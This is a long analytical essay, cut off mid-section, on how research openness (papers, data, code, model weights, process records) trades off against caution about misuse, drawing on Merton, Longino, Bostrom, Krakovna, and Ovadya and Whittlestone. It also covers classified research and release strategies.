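# Openness and caution in research: which forms of sharing matter most, and whether they can be separated

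## What research can share and what caution holds back

Openness in research means making work available for others to read, check, use and criticise. Caution means limiting or delaying a release for fear of misuse or of spreading an error. Most sciences profess openness as a norm. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Transparency in Research* (2024) quotes UNESCO's definition of open science, which covers making knowledge available and reusable for everyone and letting people outside the scientific community take part in producing and judging it. Some fields also have customs of restraint. Biologists follow safety rules that grow stricter with the risk of the microorganism, and computer security researchers commonly keep a software flaw quiet until there has been time to fix it.

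In artificial intelligence, openness and caution have come into conflict. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) discussed whether the makers of software that generates or manipulates audio, video, images and text should publish it in full. They attributed part of the disagreement to values, since some researchers consider openness fundamental and may reject any limit on principle. They argued that openness has several aspects and caution takes several forms, so a given form of caution need not conflict with every aspect of openness. They called for practices that lower risk while protecting the most important aspects of openness, but did not specify which aspects those are.

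The same tension appears in official principles. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite two principles from the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One states that AI research should remain open to all, and the other that restricting access is prudent when misuse is likely and endangers public health or safety.

### The components, and critique

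A *result* is the claim alone, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, that a theorem is true, or that a program can clone a voice. A *paper* presents the claim with its method and evidence. *Open Science in Software Engineering* (Mendez, Graziotin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a preprint, which authors post before a journal or conference has accepted it, from a postprint, whose content matches the accepted version.

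*Data* are the observations or examples behind the claim. They can be partly open, since the owners may put a description of a data set online but give out the full set only on request, for purposes they approve. *Code* is the software that ran the experiment or the analysis. In AI, it includes the programs that train, run and test a model. *Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public.

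The *record of the process* covers how the work came about. It may include laboratory notes, logs, intermediate versions of a model, and a preregistration, in which researchers state their questions and methods before they begin. There is no natural limit to how detailed this record can be. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined always-on webcams and microphones in the laboratory, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

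Other authors divide AI systems into more parts. The Linux Foundation's scheme for grading AI models has 15 components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), including separate ones for the code that prepares the data, the data used in testing and the test results. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), a law article, lists seven components of an AI system, including computing hardware and human labour. Nobody can post those two on a website, but access to them determines who can use the rest. For example, a student with a laptop gains little from the weights of a model that needs a data centre.

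*Critique* is informed public criticism of a claim by people independent of its authors. Because it is an activity, authors cannot release it, but they can make it easier or harder. *Treat societally impactful scientific insights as open-source software artifacts* (2023) lists F1000Research as a venue for open peer review, and PubPeer, PREreview and Sciety as venues for comment on preprints and published papers. Critics need something to examine, but releasing a component, such as a data set, does not ensure that anyone will examine it. More openness could even reduce critique. Mendez and colleagues report a fear, for which they knew of no evidence, that junior reviewers will soften their criticism if journals name them.

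Bostrom gave a reason why outside critique may matter more for claims about a system's safety than for claims about its capabilities. Developers get frequent objective feedback about what their system can do, because it either performs the task or fails. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so optimism can distort their judgement more there, and outside critics have more to correct.

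### What each component is good for

Lists of the purposes of openness overlap heavily. Ovadya and Whittlestone named two purposes behind the norms of machine learning: distributing the benefits of research, and speeding progress by letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work. In *Philosophy of Open Science*, Leonelli (2023) summarised the open science movement's aims as dissemination, scrutiny and re-use. In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, Elliott (2020) wrote that scientists can be transparent about different things, for different reasons and for different people. *Transparency*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship, distinguishes transparency that serves other scientists from transparency that serves decision makers and the public.

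Sharing research serves four main purposes. It lets others check whether a claim is true and build on the work in further research. It spreads the benefits of the work to people who had no part in making it. It also helps hold researchers to account by letting outsiders see what a powerful group can do, what it intends and how it decides.

| Component | Checking the claim | Building on it | Spreading its benefits | Holding researchers to account |
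|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Weak: a target for others to test by their own means | Evidence that a line of work pays off | Enough where people need only the answer | Public notice of what a group can do |
| Paper | Experts can follow the reasoning and try the method | Main source of methods and ideas | Mostly through trained readers | The authors' own account of their choices |
| Data | Outsiders can redo the analysis and look for faults in the sample | New analyses and new models | Indirect | Sight of whose records or writings went in |
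| Code | Sight of what the authors did, beside what they wrote | No need to rewrite it | Direct, for people with skill and hardware | Limited, unless the code itself decides about people |
| Weights | Tests of how a model behaves, with little view of how training produced the behaviour | Adaptation to new tasks | Direct, for people with hardware | Tests that need no permission from the maker |
| Record of the process | Sight of changed hypotheses and unreported failures | Warning of dead ends | Small | Strong: who decided what, and when |

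A second team can check a result by obtaining it again, either with the original team's materials or with materials it has built independently. Mendez and colleagues take this distinction from the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and both kinds count as reproduction here. If a group withholds its code, others cannot reproduce the result with the group's materials, but they can still reproduce it independently, with more work. Independent reproduction is also better evidence in one respect, because the second team does not inherit the original team's bugs.

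*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the Linux Foundation's scheme, arranges a model's components in tiers that build on each other. The "open tooling" tier adds the full training and running code and a set of benchmark tests, so that outsiders can check the producer's claims, find faults and make improvements. The "open science" tier adds a detailed research paper, the raw training data and intermediate versions of the weights. This order suits someone who wants to rebuild the model, but it suits accountability less well, because a regulator might learn more from the record of how a company tested its model than from the weights and the training code together.

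### Separability

A component is separable if researchers can withhold it without losing the purposes that the other components serve. Whether it is separable depends on the purpose. For example, a customer with a nut allergy can use the ingredient list on a packaged loaf of bread to decide whether to eat it, even if the baker keeps the method private. The method is separable for her purpose, but not for a rival who wants to bake the same loaf, because the list doesn't explain how to make it. A claim that a component "can be held back" is therefore incomplete unless it names the purpose.

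Open science already separates forms of sharing in some places. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes it as a set of "concrete, separable commitments": open access to papers, open data, open source code and preregistration. In his example, researchers studying logs from a company's live network may be unable to publish the logs but still able to publish their code and preregister their analysis. Le would have them declare which commitments they met and why they did not meet the others. Where the real data must stay private, *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) suggests that researchers can supply synthetic data so that others can run the code. Outsiders can then see how the analysis works and confirm that it runs, but they cannot confirm that the published numbers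 came from the real data.

Withholding part of a project makes it less open without making it safer if a competent reader can rebuild the missing part from what was released. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, relied on this point in *Clopen AI* (2016), a post for the Future of Life Institute. She argued that sharing papers and data is both more essential to research and less dangerous than sharing code, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. A neural network's results can depend on the hardware and on settings that researchers tune at length. But the difficulty that stops a malicious reader from rebuilding the system also stops an honest one from reproducing the result, so releasing only the paper is safer for the same reason that it is less useful for checking the work. Sharing for other purposes may not involve this trade-off. Someone who wants to know what a company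 is aiming at, for example, doesn't need to rebuild anything.

Krakovna's post rests on that second possibility. She argued that openness has no single axis, and she judged technical information (papers, data, code) separately from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She proposed, for instance, that developers of very advanced AI publish the code for the objective, which specifies what the system optimises for, but keep back the code that does the optimising. The public could then examine the system's aims without acquiring the means to achieve them. This assumes that the aims are written in readable code. A present-day language model's behaviour comes largely from training data and is encoded in the weights, so publishing its objective would reveal much less. Her list of technical information does not mention weights. *Unbundling AI Openness* observes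 that source code is now only one piece of an AI system and often not the most important. Any ranking of components by danger or value depends on the technology and may no longer hold when the technology changes.

Bostrom's analysis, which Krakovna had read before it was published in a journal, is fuller. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and assessed each kind of openness separately.

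- **Science and source code.** Openness brings near-term benefits and a long-term danger. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safe system needs six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A leader with close rivals cannot take those six months without giving up the lead, possibly to someone less careful.
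- **Safety techniques.** Openness is good without qualification, provided it does not spill over into revealing much else.
- **Capabilities and expectations.** The effect is mixed. Society can prepare better, but the news may also intensify the race.
- **Values, goals and governance.** Openness is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to share in a success have less reason to cut corners on safety.

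Bostrom added that a project could publish freely while advanced AI is far off, when the information would spread anyway, and close up later. But if it can close up later, its present openness does not credibly commit it to sharing the eventual benefits, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to be open. The whole argument rests on assumptions about how a race would go, and Bostrom called it tentative. The danger he describes may also arise when every developer in the race is using the shared code for its intended purpose, so it is not misuse in the ordinary sense.

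### Content, timing and distribution

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing lies a large set of choices, which Ovadya and Whittlestone sorted under three headings.

*Content* is what researchers release. It may be a system that anyone can run, a system that others can modify, source code, training data, a trained model at full or reduced strength, or a paper with more or less detail. A list of possible harmful uses is also content, and researchers can leave it out.

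*Timing* is when researchers release their work. They can publish at once, or on a fixed later date that leaves time to prepare defences. They can also reassess the risk at intervals, say every two months, or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. In a staged release, they put out increasingly powerful systems over time. Delayed release became a public controversy in 2019, when OpenAI decided not to release its full GPT-2 language model right away.

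*Distribution* is who receives a component. Under managed access, researchers give a component only to approved people, or let them use it without holding a copy. They may judge each request separately, give standing approval to people and organisations that pass an audit, or share within a trusted circle of research groups. By 2019, Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, worked only with clients it had vetted, and the voice-cloning firm Lyrebird required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to copy a voice from a recording without the speaker's consent.

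Researchers can also use legal terms to limit what others do with the work they share. *Unbundling AI Openness* describes software licences that let anyone inspect the source code but forbid them to modify it, pass it on or use it commercially. Such licences do little to stop thieves or propagandists, because they deter only people who care about being sued.

### Three hazards and the access ratchet

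The way harm would come about determines which of these choices helps. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards. A *product hazard* arises when research yields software that people can use directly to cause harm, and it matters most when the potential misusers have little skill or only a weak motive. A *data hazard* arises from detailed information, such as models, training data or code, that helps people with some technical ability but no access to first-rate researchers. An *attention hazard* arises when research draws attention to a harmful idea, such as using voice cloning for fraud.

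Different components of research carry different hazards. Weights packaged with easy-to-use software are a product hazard, while code and detailed methods are mostly data hazards. The result itself carries the attention hazard, so a laboratory that announces a capability does not reduce that hazard by withholding everything else. Remedies can also conflict. Silence about malicious uses keeps the idea from spreading, but telephone companies and online platforms may not build defences until there is some public alarm.

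There are several steps between a capability and sustained harm. Malicious people must learn of the capability and believe in it, be able to use it with the skills and tools they have, and find it worth the effort to continue. Synthetic faces show how quickly the second step can become easier. Researchers had been able to generate fairly convincing ones for well over a year before websites let anyone do so with a click. A person setting up fake accounts could then replace stolen photographs, which a reverse image search can expose, with faces that belong to nobody. By contrast, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and its makers had not shared their code.

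Ovadya and Whittlestone call this movement the *access ratchet* because access to a technology can widen but generally cannot be narrowed again. A lack of known misuse is therefore weak reassurance, since the capability may be years or only a week away from becoming an easy-to-use product. Publishing too much is also harder to correct than withholding too much, because a group can publish later but cannot recall copies already shared.

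This favours caution only if withholding achieves something in the meantime. Others may reach the same capability independently, and Ovadya and Whittlestone list further obstacles: two harmless-looking papers may combine into something dangerous, research may advance in steps too small to show where sharing should stop, and a group that ignores an agreement to hold back gains an advantage over those that keep it. For AI models the time gained may be short, though it is still worth having if someone uses it to build defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones within a few months, and recommends pairing openness, where the risks are manageable, with investment in society's ability to withstand misuse.

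### Misuse, error and commercial secrecy

A researcher who fears that a result is wrong may hold it until colleagues have reviewed it, and share a postprint instead of a preprint. If the result holds up, the reason for delay is gone. Review does not resolve a worry about misuse, and may deepen it, because a dangerous method is more dangerous once it has been shown to work. Researchers therefore have reason to show their work to more critics when they fear error, but to choose those critics carefully when they fear misuse.

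A single release can raise worries about both faults and malice. Krakovna warned against publishing the full code of a very advanced AI before its makers had debugged it and secured it against bad actors. Even ordinary research software can harm the person who runs it. Le cites a study by Rani and Rossow of 509 pieces of software and other materials that accompanied papers at leading security conferences. After scanning them automatically and removing false alarms by hand, Rani and Rossow judged that 41.6% of the prevalent findings posed potential security concerns in practical use. Le points out that reviewers of such materials ask whether the software works, which is a separate question from whether a stranger can run it safely.

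Secrecy for commercial reasons can look like caution from outside. The French company Mistral declined to give details of the training data for its openly available model Mistral 7B, citing the competitive nature of the field. Disclosing training data may also invite copyright suits. Companies can have commercial reasons to release models too. *Unbundling AI Openness* interprets Meta's release of the Llama weights as partly an attempt to make its design an industry standard and to undercut rivals who charge for access. Bostrom noted that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company competing for talent has a selfish reason to let them.

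Even without concerns about misuse, AI research is not fully open. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few AI researchers always publish runnable systems, and that they often leave out the models, data and code needed for straightforward reproduction, often for practical and commercial reasons. They did not think this justified further restriction, which carries its own risks, above all that a few wealthy groups gain disproportionate control over the technology. They wanted established procedures for publication decisions so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

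When a laboratory says it is withholding research for fear of misuse, outsiders can partly test that explanation by looking at what else it withholds. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep weights or detailed methods from the public, but a much weaker reason to refuse vetted critics access or to hide the governance rules the laboratory followed in making the decision.

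## Arguments about whether openness is a basic value of research

According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, some opponents of cautious release see openness as "a fundamental value in research". This could mean several things. Openness might be part of what makes an activity science, so that secret work doesn't count as science. It might be good in itself, whatever its consequences. Or it might be a strong default, meaning that researchers should share their work unless they have a good reason not to, because sharing usually does more good than harm.

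Claims that openness is a basic value of research differ in how much restriction they allow. If openness is part of the definition of science, a government could still have good reason to do secret research, though that research wouldn't count as science. If openness is a default, evidence that a component of the research is dangerous and of little use to critics is enough to justify withholding it. Someone who thinks openness is good in itself has a firmer objection to withholding, but things that are good in themselves can conflict. Most people who value friendship for its own sake would still report a friend who was planning a murder. Rejecting every restriction in advance requires believing both that openness is good in itself and that nothing outweighs it.

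### Merton's norms

The classic account of openness as a norm comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who described four rules that scientists hold themselves to in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Under universalism, they judge a claim without regard to the nationality, race or class of the person making it. Under "communism", by which Merton meant common ownership, findings belong to the community. Disinterestedness concerns institutions more than motives, because scientists answer to their peers, and this discourages self-serving claims whatever they privately want. Under organised scepticism, they suspend judgement and examine beliefs by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

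Merton treated openness as part of the norm that scientific findings are owned in common. He reasoned that findings come from collaboration between past and present generations, so a discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem for them. Later authors built this incentive into formal models of credit. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who did not communicate important discoveries to other scientists. People esteemed Cavendish for his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Aldous Huxley also thought such a man "selfish and anti-social".

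Cavendish's case is a problem for the claim that openness defines science. Merton treated him as a scientist who had broken the rule of openness, which could only apply to him if he was already a scientist.

Merton's essay offers more, though not conclusive, support for the claim that openness is good in itself. He wrote that the norms of science follow from the goal of extending knowledge, but that they also bind scientists "because they are believed right and good". He was reporting what scientists believe, and surveys still find that most of them endorse the norms, but this does not show that they are correct. Merton also wrote that natural philosophers three centuries earlier had defended science as a means to economic usefulness and the glory of God, and that scientists came to treat it as an end in itself as its achievements accumulated. The same could have happened to openness. If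 sharing served knowledge reliably for long enough, scientists would come to feel that it was right in itself even if all its value lay in its effects, so the strength of that feeling is poor evidence that openness is good in itself.

People can follow the norm of common ownership without following organised scepticism, and vice versa. A group can post its data and ignore every objection, while a company can keep its data private and pay a hostile team to find faults in the analysis. Merton did think that openness supported honesty. In 1942 he attributed what he saw as the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts, not to any unusual virtue in scientists. But this scrutiny comes from competent peers, and he thought the general public often could not tell real scientific authority from borrowed authority. His account of checking therefore requires that qualified critics have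 access, while his account of ownership gives everyone a claim, so a release to qualified critics alone would satisfy organised scepticism but violate common ownership.

Merton wrote about findings and their communication, which correspond to the result and the paper. People who cite him to support publishing code or weights are extending his norm to components he did not discuss. The extension may be reasonable, but it needs its own argument, because a trained model is also a tool.

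### Whether openness defines science

In *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen go further than Merton and use common ownership to distinguish science from other inquiry. They call a claim scientific if its authors make it appropriately available to the scientific community and assert no property rights that stop other researchers from accessing, using or evaluating it. Claims can meet this standard to different degrees.

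They arrive at this partly by rejecting the idea that "scientific" just means successful at finding things out. If it did, scientific error would be a contradiction in terms. Failed theories such as phlogiston would not count as science, but seeing correctly that a chair is red might. They look instead for a social norm that scientists in many fields share, and sharing work has the advantage of identifying who is taking part in the common activity. That mostly includes the humanities, but excludes alchemists who kept secret journals and cranks who publish eagerly but ignore criticism.

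Bright and Heesen's main target is commercial research. They say they wanted a definition that would let them criticise companies that hide unfavourable results, and that they have no conclusive argument for it. Readers who already agree with them about drug companies may find the definition useful, but it cannot be independent evidence that secrecy is bad, because Bright and Heesen chose it to support that criticism. Much of the harm they describe comes from selective sharing, in which a company publishes the trials that went well and withholds the others. A laboratory that withheld all the results from a line of work, good and bad, would deprive others of knowledge without distorting the published record in the same way.

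Bright and Heesen's treatment of cranks shows that their definition requires authors both to share their work and to take other people's evaluation of it seriously. The word "appropriately" leaves some room for interpretation, because they do not say whether access for vetted experts would be enough when wider release is dangerous. They also accept that sharing a particular piece of work does not guarantee its quality. So even if they are right about the word "scientific", their argument does not establish how much reliable knowledge is lost when researchers withhold a component. That depends on how criticism improves knowledge.

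### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data alone never settle which theory is right. A researcher who finds that two things occur together needs background assumptions to claim that one causes the other. These assumptions can reflect the researcher's own preferences, which colleagues who share the assumptions may not notice. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with different points of view. But some kinds of discussion only spread one group's preferences, so in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) she sets four conditions that a community must meet. The right-hand column of the table applies these conditions to the components of research.

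| Longino's condition | What it involves | What critics need |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised forums | Public places to criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning | The paper, and enough of the data and code to examine the evidence |
| Uptake of criticism | The community's beliefs change over time in response to critics | A record of corrections, replies and revised versions |
| Shared standards | Public criteria for judging theories and for deciding which criticism is relevant | The tests and thresholds the authors used, preferably fixed in advance |
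| Equality of intellectual authority | Agreement comes from argument, and no relevant viewpoint is shut out by political or economic power | Access on terms that the authors do not control |

The table omits weights because most scientific claims are not about a trained model. But if the claim is that a model refuses dangerous requests, the model is the evidence. Critics then need at least to be able to query it, but may not need a copy. What critics need depends on the claim, so a laboratory cannot meet Longino's conditions by always releasing the same set of components.

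No release can produce uptake, because a community may have excellent access to data and still keep its old beliefs. Equality of authority is also hard to supply through managed access, because somebody has to decide who gets in. A company that chooses its own critics could provide a forum, respond to their objections and publish its standards, and still leave out the people most likely to object. Longino's equality condition creates a duty to include relevant perspectives, but it does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training. An independent body that admitted critics for their competence might come close to what she wants.

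### Classified research as a test

Classified research is the nearest thing to a test of whether a closed group with internal critics can do science. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a classified community in the American national laboratories during the Cold War, with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Scientists helped run it. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, explained that scientists in the atomic energy programme judged the conflicts between security and openness themselves.

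Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, estimated that the United States had five to ten times as many pages of classified material as of open literature that reaches libraries. About four million people held security clearances, while American colleges had about 500,000 professors. The page estimates are rough, and Galison reports that specialists disagree about some of them by several orders of magnitude.

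Secret research has produced discoveries. Gamma-ray bursts were first detected by secret satellites built to detect Soviet violations of the nuclear test-ban treaty. The US National Security Agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. Bright and Heesen could say that such work was less scientific because the researchers did not share it at the time. But if this does not imply that the work was less reliable, their definition does not give defenders of openness what they most want from it, a reason to distrust closed work.

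Galison gives a more direct reason. He argues that the government spent billions of dollars on projects that could not have survived open, international review, including an atomic-powered airplane and an X-ray laser. He also says that secrecy helped protect unworkable programmes such as the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile, which cost $3.9 billion. These cases suggest that internal critics missed problems or were ignored. They are weaker as evidence about secrecy in general, because Galison does not compare the failure rates of secret and open projects, and governments also waste money on open ones.

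The classified laboratories had the forums that Longino's conditions require, and they could have had the standards and uptake too. But officials decided who could join the discussion on grounds of security, which has little to do with who would make the best critic. Need-to-know rules then divided the people they admitted. According to Galison, even the officials who decided what to classify could not compare notes across domains, so each branch developed its own routines. In *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist, a classification expert at Oak Ridge, listed among the harms of secrecy the wrong decisions people make when they lack relevant information. Some of the damage may thus have come from restrictions on sharing among insiders rather than from keeping outsiders out. A group that shared everything internally and nothing externally would be a cleaner test of the effects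 of secrecy toward outsiders.

A more pessimistic argument is that closed institutions get worse with time. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Kantrowitz's version. Secret projects bring early gains, but bad habits become normal and spread to later projects. The people who should notice the corruption are part of it, and few outsiders can correct them. Over time the state loses more than it gained. The mechanism is plausible, but the strong prediction of decline is harder to accept, since some secretive agencies have operated for decades and it is far from clear that secrecy has ruined them.

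Galison also points out that it is difficult to separate critical facts from the rest. Officials who classify a whole field, such as nuclear physics, obstruct industry and their own laboratories. If they try to remove only the critical facts, they find that facts depend on one another and that readers can often fill the gaps. For example, officials gradually loosened the rules on electromagnetic separation, one way of producing uranium for a bomb. In 1946 they released the physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum, and in 1947 the physics of the separation process, without production details. By 1952 they allowed engineering designs for single units, as long as nobody labelled them as parts of the production plant, and that label was the main secret left.

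This is a strong argument against trying to make a paper safe by deleting sentences from it. It has less force against withholding a physical material or a large file. A reader may be able to infer a missing number from the numbers around it, but would have to make enriched uranium or the weights of a large model.

### When more sharing is not more openness

Several authors have questioned whether releasing things is the right measure of openness. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, argued for "intelligent openness" in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. This standard requires data to be accessible, intelligible to the people who want to examine them, assessable for reliability, and usable by others. A hospital that posts a million unlabelled numbers has released data without being open in this sense. Meeting the standard takes more work on each release.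 The Royal Society also accepted that some data should be withheld to protect privacy, security and legitimate commercial interests.

In *Philosophy of Open Science*, Leonelli argues that open science policies tend to equate openness with sharing objects, such as data sets and papers, and that this can narrow the range of ways people do research and make existing injustices worse. She proposes understanding openness as the effort to build judicious connections between groups that work in different ways. On her view, a laboratory that works closely with a few outside groups and adapts to their needs might be more open than one that uploads everything but never corresponds with other groups.

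Relying on connections is a problem because someone has to choose whom to connect with. A file that anyone can download reaches people its authors have never heard of, including critics they would prefer to avoid. Leonelli is right that a download may be useless without help, but a laboratory could use the language of connection to justify favouring friendly partners, which would violate Longino's equality condition. Public objects and good working relationships seem to protect against different failures, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a full substitute for the other.

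In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent when they speak to the public. John reasons that non-experts usually cannot check scientists' reasoning and have to rely on the scientific community's word. If they also have a false idea of how science works, seeing the real process may destroy trust that was well placed. For example, readers who imagine that good scientists never argue about how to present awkward data could lose faith in a sound conclusion after reading the scientists' private emails.

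The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that public transparency can damage expertise. Experts often have reasons that outsiders lack the training to understand. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent reasons that sound better, or restrict themselves to actions that are easy to explain. For example, a museum curator might buy whatever draws the most visitors because that choice is easy to justify. Nguyen still thinks we need transparency, because it exposes bias and corruption, but he thinks we also need trust, even though the two conflict.

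One reply is that these arguments concern openness to the public and barely affect the case for openness to other experts. Neither gives a reason to keep data or code from a competent critic. They apply most to the record of the research process, which outsiders are likely to misread. Jasanoff (2006) adds that research depends on some freedom to try things and fail, which is a reason from within science to keep parts of that record private for a while. This is a better reason for delay than for permanent secrecy.

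There are also direct replies to John. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) defends sincerity, transparency and honesty with a focus on science journalists, who she says aim to report truth that they can verify by a deadline. That is hard to do if scientists are managing what the public hears. If concealment is discovered, it may also reduce trust more than candour would have. If the public has a false picture of science, scientists could try to correct it. John's position also creates a problem for accountability, because the people who judge what the public can handle would often be the people whose conduct the public wants to check.

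Openness and secrecy can also depend on each other, as *Openness versus secrecy?* argues from the history of early modern science. Merton gives the modern example of scientists, including Einstein, who took out patents, which are exclusive rights, to make sure that the public could use their work. Galison's is the US Department of Energy, which left research on isotope separation open until the technology showed a reasonable chance of producing practical quantities of bomb material, and then classified it. The department needed open industrial and university research to supply the next secret method.

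### Openness as a default

The claim that openness is a strong default withstands these objections best because it allows exceptions. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2012) calls openness one of the most important principles of scientific inquiry, then gives many good reasons for secrecy, including protecting priority, credit, intellectual property, research participants' privacy, and national or international security. Privacy and security protect other people, while priority and credit mostly protect the researcher. A strong default would not give way to all these reasons equally easily.

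*The Value of Openness in Open Science* defends the related position that openness is a "governing value" of science. On this view, practices meant to increase transparency and sharing can backfire and make knowledge worse, so scientists should balance openness against the other values that govern their work. The paper adopts UNESCO's very broad definition of open science, which covers free access to papers, inviting a journalist into the laboratory, technical standards for describing data, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That breadth is a reason to doubt that openness in general is fundamental in any sense, because these items have so little in common that an argument for one may not apply to another.

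A default also determines who has to justify their choice. According to Galison, after the Cold War scientists, scholars, activists and the Department of Energy itself tried to reverse the rule for classified information, so that officials would have to justify keeping something secret instead of justifying its release. He thought their limited progress depended on pressure from industry, which wanted the technical information. A published Google policy that Ovadya and Whittlestone quote falls between these two defaults. The company said it generally seeks to share its research, but reviews the potential for abuse before making it available.

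The case for openness as a default can be tested separately for each form of sharing, unlike the claims about definition and intrinsic worth. If evidence showed that withholding code prevents a lot of misuse and barely hinders the checking of results, the default for code should weaken, but the default for papers need not change. Someone who believes that openness is good in itself could accept that evidence and still regret each restriction.

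### Fairness and concentrated power

Even if a closed group could check its own work perfectly and never misled anyone, people outside it would still have a complaint, because they could not use the work, build on it or influence its direction. Merton thought that findings belong to the community because the community produced them. He cited an earlier statement of this idea by the French naturalist Réaumur, who was criticized for publishing secrets of steelmaking and asked in reply whether our discoveries are so much our own that the public has no right to them.

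Some arguments for openness concern who holds knowledge, not only whether it is correct. Whittlestone and Ovadya raised a worry about concentrated control over AI, and Galison warned that state secrecy on a large enough scale threatens democracy. Better internal review would not resolve either concern, because the knowledge would stay in the same hands.

A dispute over Longino's fourth condition shows how hard it can be to separate concerns about truth from concerns about fairness. Longino holds that arbitrarily excluding a point of view harms inquiry, because an assumption that everyone shares is hard to see. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino gives a good reason for wanting diverse investigators, but that the reason is political and not, as Longino intended, about knowledge. If Freedman is right, a closed group could do well at finding the truth,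 and outsiders would still have a case for being included, but it would have to rest on fairness.

The forms of sharing that matter for fairness differ from those that matter for checking. Releasing code and weights gives other people something they can use, while an independent audit may establish that a laboratory's claims are true without doing so. But release is sometimes a poor way to spread power, because the groups with the most computers gain most from free software. Bright and Heesen suggest that governments could instead nationalise commercial research and the companies that produce it. The publication procedures that Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted would be a milder remedy, if outsiders had a say in them. If the concern is that a few people control a technology, giving outsiders authority over those people may address it better than publishing the technology.

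The argument must also include the people a release would hurt. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that people have used face-swapping tools to harass journalists. Those journalists had no more say in the decision to publish the tools than excluded researchers have in a decision to withhold them.

### The beliefs behind the dispute

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that people who disagree about how much weight to give openness or prudence mostly differ in their more specific beliefs about why each matters, rather than in their ultimate values.

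Some of these beliefs are about risks. A person who expects serious misuse soon may accept more concentrated power to prevent it, while someone who thinks misuse is remote will not think that justified. Caution can also frighten people needlessly, since withholding research makes it seem more dangerous than it is.

Other arguments are about whether secrecy works. If another group will publish the same thing next month, withholding it may achieve nothing. Officials who handle classified information distinguish a secret such as a planned troop movement from a technical fact such as the number of neutrons uranium gives off when it splits. Anyone with enough effort and equipment can find out the technical fact, so secrecy can only delay its discovery. People also disagree about whether public research helps defenders more than attackers. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that secrecy is reportedly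 still crucial for filtering spam, where attackers could use a published method to get around the filter.

The remaining beliefs are about future needs. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems fairly soon has reason to develop careful release procedures now, even if present systems do not require them. For someone who does not expect such systems for a long time, the procedures are a burden with little benefit.

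Whittlestone and Ovadya offer this as a hypothesis and report no survey to support it, but there is some indirect evidence for it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one prominent critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype. A person could raise these objections about efficacy and motive without thinking openness sacred. Researchers who generally favour openness also accept the custom of delaying the announcement of software flaws when they can see that the delay lets someone fix them. The same three kinds of belief are at issue in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models.

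But values may also shape beliefs. A researcher who loves openness will find it easy to believe that secrecy never works, while fear of misuse will make it easy to believe that a short delay is enough to prevent harm. Testing the hypothesis properly would require checking whether people change their position on a release when they change their mind about its effects.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone held the same factual beliefs. Suppose all sides agreed that withholding a program for a year would save a thousand people from fraud and deprive ten thousand researchers abroad of a year of useful work. They could still disagree about which loss was worse, or about how much modest but certain benefit to give up to avoid a very small chance of catastrophe. They might also disagree about whether the researchers had a right to the findings while the people at risk of fraud had no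 such right to protection. Whittlestone and Ovadya expect such cases to require ethical argument, and suggest learning from fields such as bioethics.

They also suggest avoiding some of these conflicts by assessing risk before research begins, as review boards do for studies on human subjects. Researchers could then decide not to pursue a dangerous project, and would have nothing to withhold. Assessing risk this early is difficult in AI because so much of the work develops general abilities with many uses. It could also shift the dispute from what researchers may publish to what they may study, and someone would still need the authority to decide.

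## Formal models of sharing and withholding

Arguments about a release often depend on how researchers, attackers and defenders would respond to it. A formal model describes their behaviour with simple rules, and the modeller works out the consequences. This can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, but not whether real laboratories follow the rules.

### Why self-interested scientists might share

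Under the priority rule in science, the first person to publish a discovery gets all the credit for it. The rule rewards scientists for publishing a finished discovery quickly. It also seems to reward secrecy before that point, because sharing a partial result might help a competitor finish first.

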